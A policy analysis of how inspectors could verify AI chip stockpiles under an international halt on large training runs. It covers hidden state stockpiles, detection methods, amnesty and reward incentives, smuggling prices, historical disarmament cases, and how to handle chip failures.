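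Other owners may not realize they have anything unusual to declare. Chips can change hands several times, and the companies involved may have no obvious connection to AI. Grunewald describes Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, inspectors who visited only AI companies and cloud providers could have missed the owner of these servers.

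MIRI's draft makes the host state responsible for declaring chips, but the host state may not know about them either. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips only in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). Malaysia would have no permit records for chips that left before then, and it might wrongly assume they were still in the country.

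Even with permits, customs records can be wrong. In June 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers whose paperwork did not identify them as containing AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure in October with the same problem. If officers had missed these shipments, Malaysia would have had no record of the chips, and neither would the next country unless its own customs office looked more closely.

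An agreement could make honest declarations less risky by letting a state declare a chip without explaining how it arrived, and by barring other governments from using the declaration to prosecute anyone. The United States might resist, because it would give up evidence against people who broke its export laws. But without some such protection, a government that wanted to file a complete declaration would be asking its companies to incriminate themselves, and many of them would probably stay quiet.

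## Looking for stockpiles that a state has hidden

A government can get dealers to declare their chips by promising not to prosecute them, and its police can search for chips that remain undeclared. Neither method works when the government itself is hiding the chips. Suppose Arvenia's defense ministry bought 10,000 H100s through a contractor two years before anyone proposed an agreement, then left them off the declaration. Inspectors could verify all 89,000 chips that Arvenia did declare and still learn nothing about the other 10,000.

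### What 10,000 hidden chips could do

How hard inspectors need to look depends on how quickly the missing chips could train a dangerous model:

**time = operations in the training run ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)**

The figures in MIRI's draft imply about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second for each H100, roughly half its peak 8-bit speed. The table applies that rate to MIRI's banned level of 10²⁴ operations and to a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest known runs of 2025.

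| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach MIRI's banned level | Time to repeat a top run of 2025 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years |
| 5,000 | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 58 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 6 days |

Companies seldom disclose the size of their training runs, but their data centers indicate how large a run they could do in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, enough to repeat the 2025 run in a little over five days. A developer that used the whole site for three months could perform almost 9 × 10²⁷ operations. A hidden stockpile of 100,000 chips would need almost three years to perform as many, and one of 10,000 chips would need 27 years.

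If other countries kept building larger models, Arvenia would fall far behind with its 10,000 chips. The chips would matter much more under an agreement that stopped everyone else from doing so. Better algorithms would also make them more useful. After two years of improvement at the historical rate, Arvenia could match the 2025 run in about 64 days instead of 19 months.

A state could spread the chips across several buildings. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run split among 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each, and suggest that a state could easily afford it even if it cost 30 percent more than a run at one site. If the added cost came entirely from a longer run, training would take 75 days instead of 58.

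### What a running site gives away

At 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts. Servers, network equipment and cooling bring the total to between 10 and 15 megawatts, almost all of which turns into heat that the operator has to remove.

Cooling equipment makes large sites visible from space. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how researchers estimate a site's capacity by combining satellite images of its chillers with permits and hardware specifications. A site with 10,000 H100s might occupy only 2,000 square meters but need cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which Koopmanschap and Barten point out is an odd combination. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

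A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Koopmanschap and Barten support their estimate with a test by Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognize data centers in satellite images. The software identified every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. This is weak evidence for a global search, because the sample was small and the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

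Thermal images could show the heat directly. Landsat satellites take them at a resolution of about 100 meters, so a 2,000-square-meter building would fill only a fifth of one pixel. Newer commercial satellites can reach 3.5 meters. But even these images show only that a building is hot, so Arvenia could put its chips in a factory that already gave off heat.

AI chips are also hard to identify from electricity records. Chips in constant use draw about the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, and most data center power does not go to AI. Arvenia's own utilities would also have to hand over the records.

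A state could avoid the grid by using naval reactors, for example. Scher and Thiergart note that the U.S. Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to produce tens of megawatts or more. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about using electricity supply to find hidden chips, because satellites can see large transmission lines, and burying a line takes a long time and involves visible construction. They also suggest visiting every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data center. These checks would help find a site with 100,000 chips, but one with 10,000 might not need a new transmission line.

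The best place to hide AI chips may be a known data center, such as a government's classified computing center. It already has suitable power and cooling, and its guards have a plausible reason to turn inspectors away. Satellite images can't show whether the servers inside contain AI chips. Harack and colleagues likewise argue that watching a rival without its cooperation can reveal the general pattern of its investments in computing and power, but not reliably what the computers are doing.

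Moving the chips underwater would hide their heat better. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) calculate that a coastal current of only 0.17 meters per second could keep the warming from a 200-megawatt site within the sea's natural temperature variation. They still consider underwater sites less likely than underground ones or disguised industrial buildings, mainly because large training runs need frequent repairs. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

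Searchers are most likely to find a hidden site while the state is building it. Teague and colleagues warn that a power cable laid before inspections began would leave no distinguishing signal, and the same is largely true of a building on land that was finished by then. Analysts could check old satellite images, but images from a boom year would show many construction sites. After a halt in chip production, companies would have much less reason to build AI data centers, so a new building with 10 megawatts of cooling would attract more attention. This wouldn't help searchers find a site that Arvenia finished before the halt.

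A halt would also keep computing power from becoming easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart report that the work chips do per watt has grown by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued, a hidden site that drew 10 megawatts could hold more than 2.5 times as much computing power after two years of upgrades. With no new chips to install, its capacity would stay roughly the same.

### How small a site could searchers find?

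*If Anyone Builds It* takes the optimistic view that intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. For smaller sites, it relies on the host country's own authorities to search while inspectors oversee them, which would help little if that country is hiding the chips.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for secret data centers would be reliable enough to enforce an agreement, and they would rather track the chips themselves. They think a state that had the chips could probably hide sites of 5,000 each, because each site would need only about 6 megawatts. Their doubts conflict less than they seem to with the optimistic view, which also comes from people at MIRI. That view concerns single sites of 10,000 chips or more, while the doubts are mostly about a state that splits its chips among smaller sites.

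Koopmanschap and Barten explain most of the remaining disagreement by separating ordinary sites from concealed ones:

| H100-equivalents at one site | Total power | Likely signs | Could outsiders find it? |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Substation, transmission lines, many chillers | Probably, but a state might hide it |
| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment | Probably, unless a state hides it well |
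| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital | Hard even without concealment |
| 100 | 0.1–0.15 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost certainly not from images or power use |

Public searches for datacenters give reason for caution about the second row. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that sites below 100 megawatts are less likely to be reported and could together hold a significant amount of computing power. These sites are in the United States, where researchers can read building permits, and their owners mostly aren't hiding them from inspectors. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and can recruit informants, but they would be searching a country that was trying to stop them.

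MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes more confidently that several methods together would make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep an illicit training operation spread over many places secret. Combining methods helps, because a building that looks normal may still use too much electricity. But a government could defeat several methods at once, for example by putting the chips in a classified data center with its own generator.

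### Chips in storage

Arvenia could make its chips much harder to find by leaving them switched off, because they would then not show up in thermal images or electricity records. At eight chips per server, 10,000 H100s fill 1,250 servers. If each boxed server takes up a cubic meter and Arvenia stacks them three meters high, they cover about 420 square meters, roughly the area of a basketball court.

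Arvenia couldn't train AI models with the chips while they were in boxes. To use them, it would have to move 1,250 servers into a building with at least 10 megawatts of power and cooling. It could prepare the building in advance and describe it as an ordinary data center. Inspectors would then have to detect the move or the activity that followed.

A small stockpile would allow more time for detection than a large one. With 10,000 chips, Arvenia would need 19 months to repeat the 2025 training run. A site with 100,000 chips would be far easier to spot, but it would finish the run in 58 days. Under MIRI's much lower limit, even 10,000 chips could complete a banned run on the second day, before most satellite analysts would have noticed anything.

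Only people who enter a building can see the chips stored there, which is a serious gap in any plan that relies on watching buildings from outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one independent check among several, which is about as far as they can be relied on. Stored chips could also be traced through whoever sold and delivered them.

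### Purchase records

Nvidia's old sales records might show that it sold 10,000 H100s to an Arvenian contractor. If none of their serial numbers appear in Arvenia's declaration, inspectors can ask the contractor where the chips went. Scher and colleagues think that even classified government projects will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. The sale also took place before anyone had proposed an agreement, so its records deserve more trust.

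This works much less well for a state that makes its own chips, since the factory, the seller and the buyer all answer to the same government. A state could also buy through smugglers or report working chips as destroyed. Even if a state truthfully says it resold its chips, inspectors could have to trace them through a chain of foreign companies, some of which may no longer exist. A halt would give inspectors more time to trace these chips, as it would with smuggled ones.

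Investigators can at least use records to estimate how large a hidden stockpile could be. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI couldn't match to a company, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and most of those chips probably belong to ordinary owners nobody has identified. But the limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s could repeat the 2025 run in six days.

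A better estimate for a single country would help more. A 5 percent error in the count of chips in China would have been about 90,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to repeat the 2025 run in 64 days. Satellites would have a reasonable chance of spotting that many chips if the chips ran in one place. Purchase records and satellites together could make a very large secret project risky, but a state could still hide a stockpile like Arvenia's.

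### People who know about the chips

The people in Arvenia who ordered the chips, paid for them and drove the trucks could help reveal the stockpile. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report led by researchers at RAND, describes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three rely on people and are available now: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. The other three rely on security features in chips or on devices attached to them, and many of these still need years of development.

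The report describes satellite images as less robust and gives them only a supporting role. It also says that nobody knows how well the methods that rely on people would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. Intelligence may convince only the agency that collected it, because the agency can't reveal its sources.

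A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. If each person who knows has the same independent chance p of reporting the chips in a given year, then

**chance that someone reports them = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

where n is the number of people. Suppose p is half a percent. A running data center with 200 staff who know its purpose would have a 63 percent chance of exposure within a year. A warehouse with ten people in on the secret would have a 5 percent chance, and still only 22 percent after five years. The real odds for the warehouse are probably worse, because a government would pick its most loyal officials and give them a reason to fear talking.

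Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months, which require many people. Constant repairs alone would require technicians on site or nearby. Chips in storage need almost nobody, so the methods based on people are also weakest against a stockpile that Arvenia hasn't started to use. A small, loyal group would weaken all three methods at once, so they are less independent than they seem.

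Governments could still improve the odds of finding hidden stockpiles. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts whistleblowers first among eight ways to uncover or prevent covert projects. Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards modeled on a U.S. financial regulator's program that pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. That program has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft includes asylum but leaves out rewards, partly because a government might see them as paying its citizens to betray their country.

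Interviews would work best with people who had no part in the decision to cheat. A driver who delivered servers to a military base three years ago may not know that the delivery was secret, and inspectors could compare his account with the shipping records. Scher also proposes research on lie detection but acknowledges that scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

### Getting inside a suspected site

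A tip or a strange satellite image can justify a search, but it doesn't prove that a state has hidden chips. MIRI's draft agreement lets a government that suspects a hidden site request a challenge inspection. If its Executive Council orders one, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. During that time, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. Arvenia might manage to remove two servers under those conditions, but it would find it very hard to remove 1,250.

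The weak point is the Executive Council, which must approve each inspection by consensus. The United States and China would be its first members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but a country might also refuse because the site held military secrets.

The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. If software checked 50,000 industrial buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, inspectors would need 25 years to visit the 500 false alarms. They would have to use other evidence to shorten the list first.

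The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a country no right to refuse a challenge inspection. But as Scher points out, no member has ever used the procedure, so there is little evidence of how it would work against a government determined to resist.

### South Africa and Syria

Two earlier disarmament cases show how much the host government's attitude matters. South Africa made highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons at a plant near Pretoria until 1990. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its nuclear material to the IAEA. It did not reveal until 1993 that it had built six bombs and taken them apart before joining the treaty.

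South Africa had already stopped production, so inspectors had a fixed production history to reconstruct. They used the plant's operating records to estimate how much enriched uranium it could have made, and compared that with the amount declared. Their first calculations showed apparent discrepancies. After further work, with broad access to sites and staff, they concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. This did not prove that nothing was missing, but it was enough for other governments to accept that South Africa had disarmed.

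Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American military action. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors soon found gaps, and Syria amended its declaration repeatedly over the following years. One amendment added a facility for making the poison ricin. By January 2016, all the declared weapons had been destroyed. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible.

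Estimating how many chips factories made resembles the South African case. Chipmakers keep detailed records, and a halt would give inspectors a completed production history to check. Unlike in South Africa, inspectors would have to deal with many plants and owners, but foreign companies that had no part in the deception would hold many of the records.

The search for Arvenia's 10,000 chips is much more like the search in Syria than the one in South Africa. South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted to be believed, so it had good reason to help inspectors resolve discrepancies, while Arvenia would want them to stay unresolved. In one respect, the inspectors' job would be even harder than in Syria. Inspectors there could test samples for traces of chemical agents, but servers leave no trace in a warehouse after they are removed.

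The biggest difference between the two searches is the halt. Inspectors in Syria had to look for new production as well as old weapons, because Syria could make more sarin after they destroyed its declared stock. Under the halt, Arvenia couldn't make or buy new H100s to replace any that inspectors found.

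## How scarcity changes the reasons to declare or conceal

After a halt, nobody could buy replacement chips, so Arvenia would give up more by declaring its 10,000 hidden H100s but would also lose more if inspectors found them. Which effect is stronger depends on who holds the chips and what the agreement lets holders do with declared chips.

### Three kinds of holder

A private owner, such as a cloud company, has the least to lose by declaring its chips. Scher and colleagues propose banning large training runs but letting companies keep running existing AI models for customers. Some owners would have to move their chips to monitored sites. Owners would probably worry more about a later change in the rules, because a government that couldn't buy chips might ration them or take some for its own use, and it would start with the chips on its list. An owner who hid chips would avoid that, but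 couldn't advertise them to customers or ask the manufacturer to repair them. Any employee who knew about them could also report the owner.

A company that bought from a smuggler already faces many of the drawbacks of hiding its chips. Nvidia refuses all service and support for diverted systems, according to *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026). The article's sources add that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of U.S. sanctions. If the agreement treated smuggled chips as contraband, a buyer that declared them could lose them. Before a halt, the buyer could pay to replace a seized server, but a halt would make replacements scarce, and a seizure might then put a small company out of business.

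A government would worry more about its rivals than about money. If the world's stock of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a secret reserve equal to 1 percent of it would shrink to 0.16 percent of the total in two years. After a halt, the reserve would stay at about 1 percent, making it much more valuable. Declaring it would also reveal its location to rivals who might attack it. An attack on a data center does more lasting damage when the victim can't buy new chips, and the largest site holds about 2.5 percent of the world's computing power. But a government caught hiding chips could face sanctions, and its rivals might abandon the agreement and restart their own factories.

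### When concealment pays

For an owner who cares only about money, concealment pays when

**value of unrestricted use > chance of discovery × penalty + benefits reserved for declared chips**

The value of unrestricted use is the extra benefit an owner gets from hiding a chip instead of declaring it. The penalty includes losing the chip.

Suppose a chip costs $30,000, and its owner could earn an extra $10,000 over its lifetime by using it without restrictions. If inspectors find an undeclared chip, they confiscate it and fine the owner $20,000. Owners who declare get repairs worth $3,000. The chance of discovery is 25 percent, the median rate that Epoch AI assumes for smuggling. The table shows what happens if the chip's price and the value of unrestricted use both rise fivefold, first if the fine stays the same and then if it rises too.

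| Per chip | Normal price | Fivefold price, same fine | Fivefold price, fivefold fine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Price | $30,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Value of unrestricted use | $10,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Penalty (lost chip plus fine) | $50,000 | $170,000 | $250,000 |
| 25 percent of the penalty | $12,500 | $42,500 | $62,500 |
| Repairs for declared chips | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected cost of hiding | $15,500 | $45,500 | $65,500 |
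| Does hiding pay? | No | Yes | No |

Scarcity raises both sides of the condition. Hiding is profitable for the owner in the middle column only because the fine and the value of repairs didn't keep up with the price. To deter this owner, inspectors would need a 28 percent chance of discovering the chip, compared with 14 percent at the normal price. An agreement should therefore set fines as a multiple of the market price. Repairs would probably also become more valuable, since owners couldn't replace a broken chip. If repairs were worth $15,000, this owner would declare even with the old fine.

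The result depends heavily on the assumption that unrestricted use is worth a third of the chip's price. Unrestricted use might be worth almost nothing to a company that only runs chatbots, because the agreement would allow that work. But if owners expected their government to confiscate declared chips, hiding a chip would save its full $150,000 price, and none of the penalties in the table would deter them. A believable promise to leave declared chips with their owners probably matters more than the size of the fine.

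Prices might also rise less than fivefold. A ban on large training runs would free many chips for other work, which could hold prices down for the first year or two.

### The H20 ban and gray-market prices

The closest evidence of how people behave when chips are scarce comes from China, where U.S. export controls have created a local shortage. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to be weak enough to sell there legally, but the U.S. government restricted it too in April 2025, then agreed in July to allow sales again. In those three months, Chinese dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of more powerful, banned chips, according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025).

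Epoch AI converts those sales to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. China had legally imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban. The dealers therefore sold nearly as much computing power as those legal imports had supplied in an average three-month period.

Some dealers had prepared for the shortage. Gate of the Era, one of the largest sellers, registered as a company in February 2025, when people were already speculating about a ban. Wu and Olcott report that it and its affiliates sold close to $400 million worth of servers. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips cost more than 4 million yuan in mid-May. By late July, after more servers had arrived, the price was 3 to 3.5 million yuan, still about 50 percent above the American price. Distributors noticed a clear drop in sales once the H20 ban eased.

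Gray-market prices have risen past Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. In late 2025, a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s cost about 4 million yuan in China, only about 20 percent more than in the United States. Pan and colleagues found that by the end of April 2026, after U.S. prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with smuggling, the price had reached 7 million yuan, or about $1 million, against $550,000 in the United States. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a black-market price of $2.8 million on November 9. By November 26, dealers were asking up to $3.4 million, or 5 to 6 times the American price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

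Legal imports did little to relieve this shortage. In 2026 the US government loosened its restrictions on the more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent of sales, but its conditions complicated approvals and the Chinese government was reportedly hesitant to buy, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

These prices show that some buyers will pay far more than normal for chips that Nvidia won't repair, and that dealers will find chips to sell them. It is harder to tell how much of the $1 billion was due to the H20 ban, because the B200 first reached China in large quantities in May 2025, a month after the ban began, and many buyers would have wanted it anyway.

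The episode is also a poor model of a worldwide halt. Factories outside China were still making chips, so a smuggler could buy a server at the American price and sell it for much more in China. After a halt, smugglers would have to get chips from someone's existing stock, and American prices would probably rise too. Smugglers profit from the difference between the two prices, which could shrink even as chips became scarcer everywhere.

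These buyers may not have been hiding anything from their own government either, since the trade is legal in China as long as someone has paid the import tariffs. If China joined an agreement, the owner of an undeclared chip would also have to hide it from the Chinese police.

### The cost of leaving chips idle

Scarcity could also make hidden chips easier to find, because their owners would lose more income by leaving them unused. In April 2026, renting a B300 server in China cost as much as 190,000 yuan (about $28,000) a month, according to Pan and colleagues. At that rate, an owner who stored 1,250 of these servers would give up about $35 million a month. To earn that money, the owner would have to power and cool the servers and find customers, which would give inspectors more chances to notice the servers.

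Owners' response to a recent American rule supports this argument. On November 19, 2026, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips in other countries. Within a week, sellers were offering thousands of B300s originally meant for data centers that served those companies (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Data centers in Asia were also trying to rent their spare capacity to Americans. These owners evidently preferred selling or renting out their chips to leaving them idle. But a sale doesn't always make a chip easier to find, and one dealer in Shenzhen claimed that his customers included Russians and Iranians.

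A shortage can also bring old hardware back into use. In June 2026, the price of five-year-old A100 servers in China tripled to as much as $82,000, and buyers were adapting gaming cards for AI work, according to James (2026), *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. After a halt, owners would have good reason to keep machines they would otherwise scrap.

Chips in use aren't always in large, visible sites. During the H20 ban, the main buyers were independent data center operators, along with smaller companies in technology, finance and health care. Their projects were much smaller than those of the big technology companies, and small sites would be hard for inspectors to spot from outside.

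The lost rent would do little to deter a government that wants a secret reserve of chips. Losing $35 million a month would matter little to a major power, and governments routinely pay to store weapons they hope never to use.

### American tires in 1942

The United States tried requiring people to declare a scarce good during the Second World War. In early 1942, Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut off nearly 90 percent of America's natural rubber supply, according to Kugel (Warfare History Network). The government stopped ordinary sales of new tires, but about 30 million drivers already had tires on their cars, and some had more in their garages.

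Under the Idle Tire Purchase Plan, the owner of a private car could keep five tires and had to sell any other usable ones to the government. Owners also had to file a form listing the tires they kept. Mahwah Museum's *This Day in History* (1942) adds that they had to register the serial numbers.

The government enforced the plan by controlling gasoline. According to a newspaper notice in Norwood Historical Society's *EFFECTIVE NOV. 22. IT WILL BE ILLEGAL TO USE GASOLINE*, from November 22, 1942, it was illegal to drive a private car on gasoline if the owner or a relative in the household had an extra tire. Under the notice, false statements carried severe penalties. Dealers could keep tires for sale if they reported them. GovInfo's *Ration Order. No. 5 C, Mileage Rationing* required drivers to have their tires inspected periodically to keep receiving gasoline.

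Kugel writes that some drivers handed in their extra tires and others did not. A black market flourished, and at one point midway through the war a good used tire sold for nearly $50, about five times the regulated price of a new one, according to Antiques & Auction News' *Tire Rationing During World War II*. An owner who sold to the government then for close to the regulated price gave up most of what a black-market buyer would have paid.

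Chip negotiators could copy the link between tire records and gasoline. Drivers needed more gasoline every few weeks and could get it only if their records were in order. But an inspector could count the tires on a car without learning about any in the garage, and inspectors at declared data centers could likewise miss chips kept elsewhere. The government was also enforcing the plan on its own citizens during a war, whereas no comparable authority could force the United States or China to hand over extra chips.

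### Making it worthwhile to declare

An amnesty would mainly help people who bought from smugglers. It would have to let them keep their chips, because few would hand over a $3.4 million server to avoid a prosecution that might never happen. It would also have to protect their suppliers. In December 2025, the U.S. Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) warns that defendants in such cases risk significant prison time.

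China would need to forgive unpaid tariffs as well. Some smugglers label their shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), so they presumably don't pay the correct duty on the chips. The amnesty should cover only chips acquired before its announcement, and governments should offer it only once, because owners who expected another amnesty could keep using their chips in secret until then.

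Buying the chips would help owners who feared confiscation, but it could be very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents to China through 2025. Buying them all would cost about $20 billion at $30,000 each, or $100 billion at $150,000. A halt would reduce the risk that a purchase program encourages more smuggling. While factories are running, offering $150,000 for a $30,000 chip would lead smugglers to bring in more, but after a halt there would be no cheap new supply. Owners might still hold out if they expected prices to keep rising, so the government should announce from the start that its offer will fall over time. It could save money by paying only to move the chips to a monitored site and letting their owners keep renting them out.

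Governments could also reserve spare parts for registered chips, as the tire plan reserved gasoline for drivers who followed the rules. This would probably deter fewer people than it seems, because Chinese buyers already pay several times the normal price for chips that Nvidia refuses to service. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops in China that salvage components from the dead circuit boards of banned chips. After a halt, those shops would gradually run short of boards unless they could get them from declared sites, which is another reason to keep failed chips locked up there. The shortage would affect the owner of a running cluster, but a government storing unused chips wouldn't need repairs until it started using them.

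Rewards for informants have the advantage of growing with the price of chips. An informant who received 10 percent of the value of a hidden stockpile of 1,250 B300 servers would get about $69 million at $550,000 per server and $425 million at $3.4 million per server. For export violations, CNAS recommends a reward program and a law that would let private citizens sue smugglers and keep part of the penalty. It calculates that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million, which exceeds the annual budget of the bureau that enforces the controls. Large rewards would also attract false reports, and MIRI's draft agreement would allow inspectors only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

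These measures would have little effect on a government that was hiding its own chips. Its main reason to declare them would be to get its rivals to do the same. Scher and colleagues also propose offering participating states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions where stronger incentives are needed.

Neither offer removes the fear of an attack on declared sites, and the draft's plan to gather chips into fewer places could make it worse, because large sites are easier to destroy. Spreading the chips out would make them safer but give inspectors many more buildings to visit.

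## Keeping the count accurate, and the comparison with continued production

Once inspectors have registered every declared chip, they have to keep the register correct for as long as the agreement lasts, which Scher and colleagues think could be decades. A halt stops additions to the stock, but owners will still repair, sell and move chips and strip servers for parts, and some chips will fail. Each of these changes gives a cheating owner a chance to take a working chip off the register.

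### How often chips fail

Inspectors need to know the normal failure rate to judge whether an owner is writing off too many chips. The most quoted figure, about 9 percent a year, is based on interrupted jobs rather than dead chips, as Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* Most memory errors clear up when the chip switches to a spare section of memory and the job restarts. The figure comes from Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model, which recorded 419 interruptions in 54 days. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, converted the interruptions that came from chips and their memory into the yearly rate, or 27 percent over three years.

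A newer Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), describes a recurring job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Faulty chips and their memory caused about 32 percent of these interruptions. If each server holds eight chips, those faults caused about 3.3 interruptions per 100 chips a year, roughly a third of the Llama 3 rate, which also counts interruptions.

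Few public studies count chip replacements. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta, a computer system at the University of Illinois. Its staff replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, or about 0.4 and 0.8 percent a year. The A100s had 14,821 serious errors in those 895 days, about 3,700 for every chip replaced.

Old chips can do about as well. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand V100s, a model Nvidia introduced in 2017. There were 58 incidents, but only one chip had to be removed. The table applies all these rates to the Arvenian data center with 40,000 H100s.

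| Evidence | What it counts | Per 100 chips a year | At a site with 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Delta, A100s | Chips replaced | 0.4 | 150 |
| Delta, H100s | Chips replaced | 0.8 | 330 |
| Second-hand V100s | Chips replaced | 0.8 | 310 |
| Meta, 2026 | Interruptions from chips or their memory | 3.3 | 1,300 |
| Meta, 2024 | Interruptions from chips or their memory | 9 | 3,600 |

Two replacements are too few to estimate a rate precisely. By the usual statistical test, the true rate for Delta's H100s could be from 0.1 to 3 percent a year, or 40 to 1,200 chips a year at the Arvenian site. Delta's chips were also in use only about half the time or less, so a site that trains models day and night might lose a larger share.

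Other evidence also gives a wide range. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, looks at Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled cages, more than 90 percent of the chips nearest the cold air survived six years, compared with a little over 60 percent of those farthest from it. Those groups lost up to about 2 and 8 percent of their chips a year, respectively. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month and that the vendor had to repair many of the failures. IBM's rate probably includes faults in every part of a server, so it is weak evidence of how many AI chips died.

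### False reports of failure

Suppose 330 chips fail at the Arvenian site in a year, but the site reports 730 failures and the government takes the other 400 chips, which still work. The reported failure rate is 1.8 percent, well within the range consistent with the Delta data, so inspectors who only compared failure rates would have no strong reason to object. Four hundred H100s are enough to reach MIRI's banned level of training in about a month. If Arvenia did this every year for five years, it would have 2,000 diverted chips.

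Inspectors could narrow the range by collecting failure data from every declared site, which would soon give them a far better sample than Delta's. But sites differ in cooling and workload, as Titan's cages did, so Arvenia could still blame a high failure rate on its cooling.

A broken chip is also hard to define. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training jobs, uses the term "hardware-operable failure" for a fault that stops the job but leaves the chip usable without a reset or repair. In 19 large jobs at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. In a separate study of 256 chips, restarting the training software resolved 73 percent of failures. An owner could truthfully report all of these as failures even though the chips still work.

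Some chips fail only intermittently. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers, in some cases after several days of investigation. Meta reduced its interruptions partly by aggressively isolating malfunctioning chips. A company with plenty of chips may reasonably stop using one that makes rare errors, but a secret project with no other supply might still want it.

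### Certified destruction

MIRI's rule that a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction would stop this kind of cheating. Arvenia could report 730 failures, but it would have to present 730 chips for inspectors to destroy. It would lose a working chip with each false report and gain nothing.

When a chip fails, a technician could record its serial number and put the chip in the site's locked room. On their next visit, inspectors would match each chip to the register and check the tag they attached when they first counted it. They would then crush or shred the whole package, including the memory stacks, since somebody might reuse good memory from a chip with a dead processor. They would remove the chip from the register only after destroying it.

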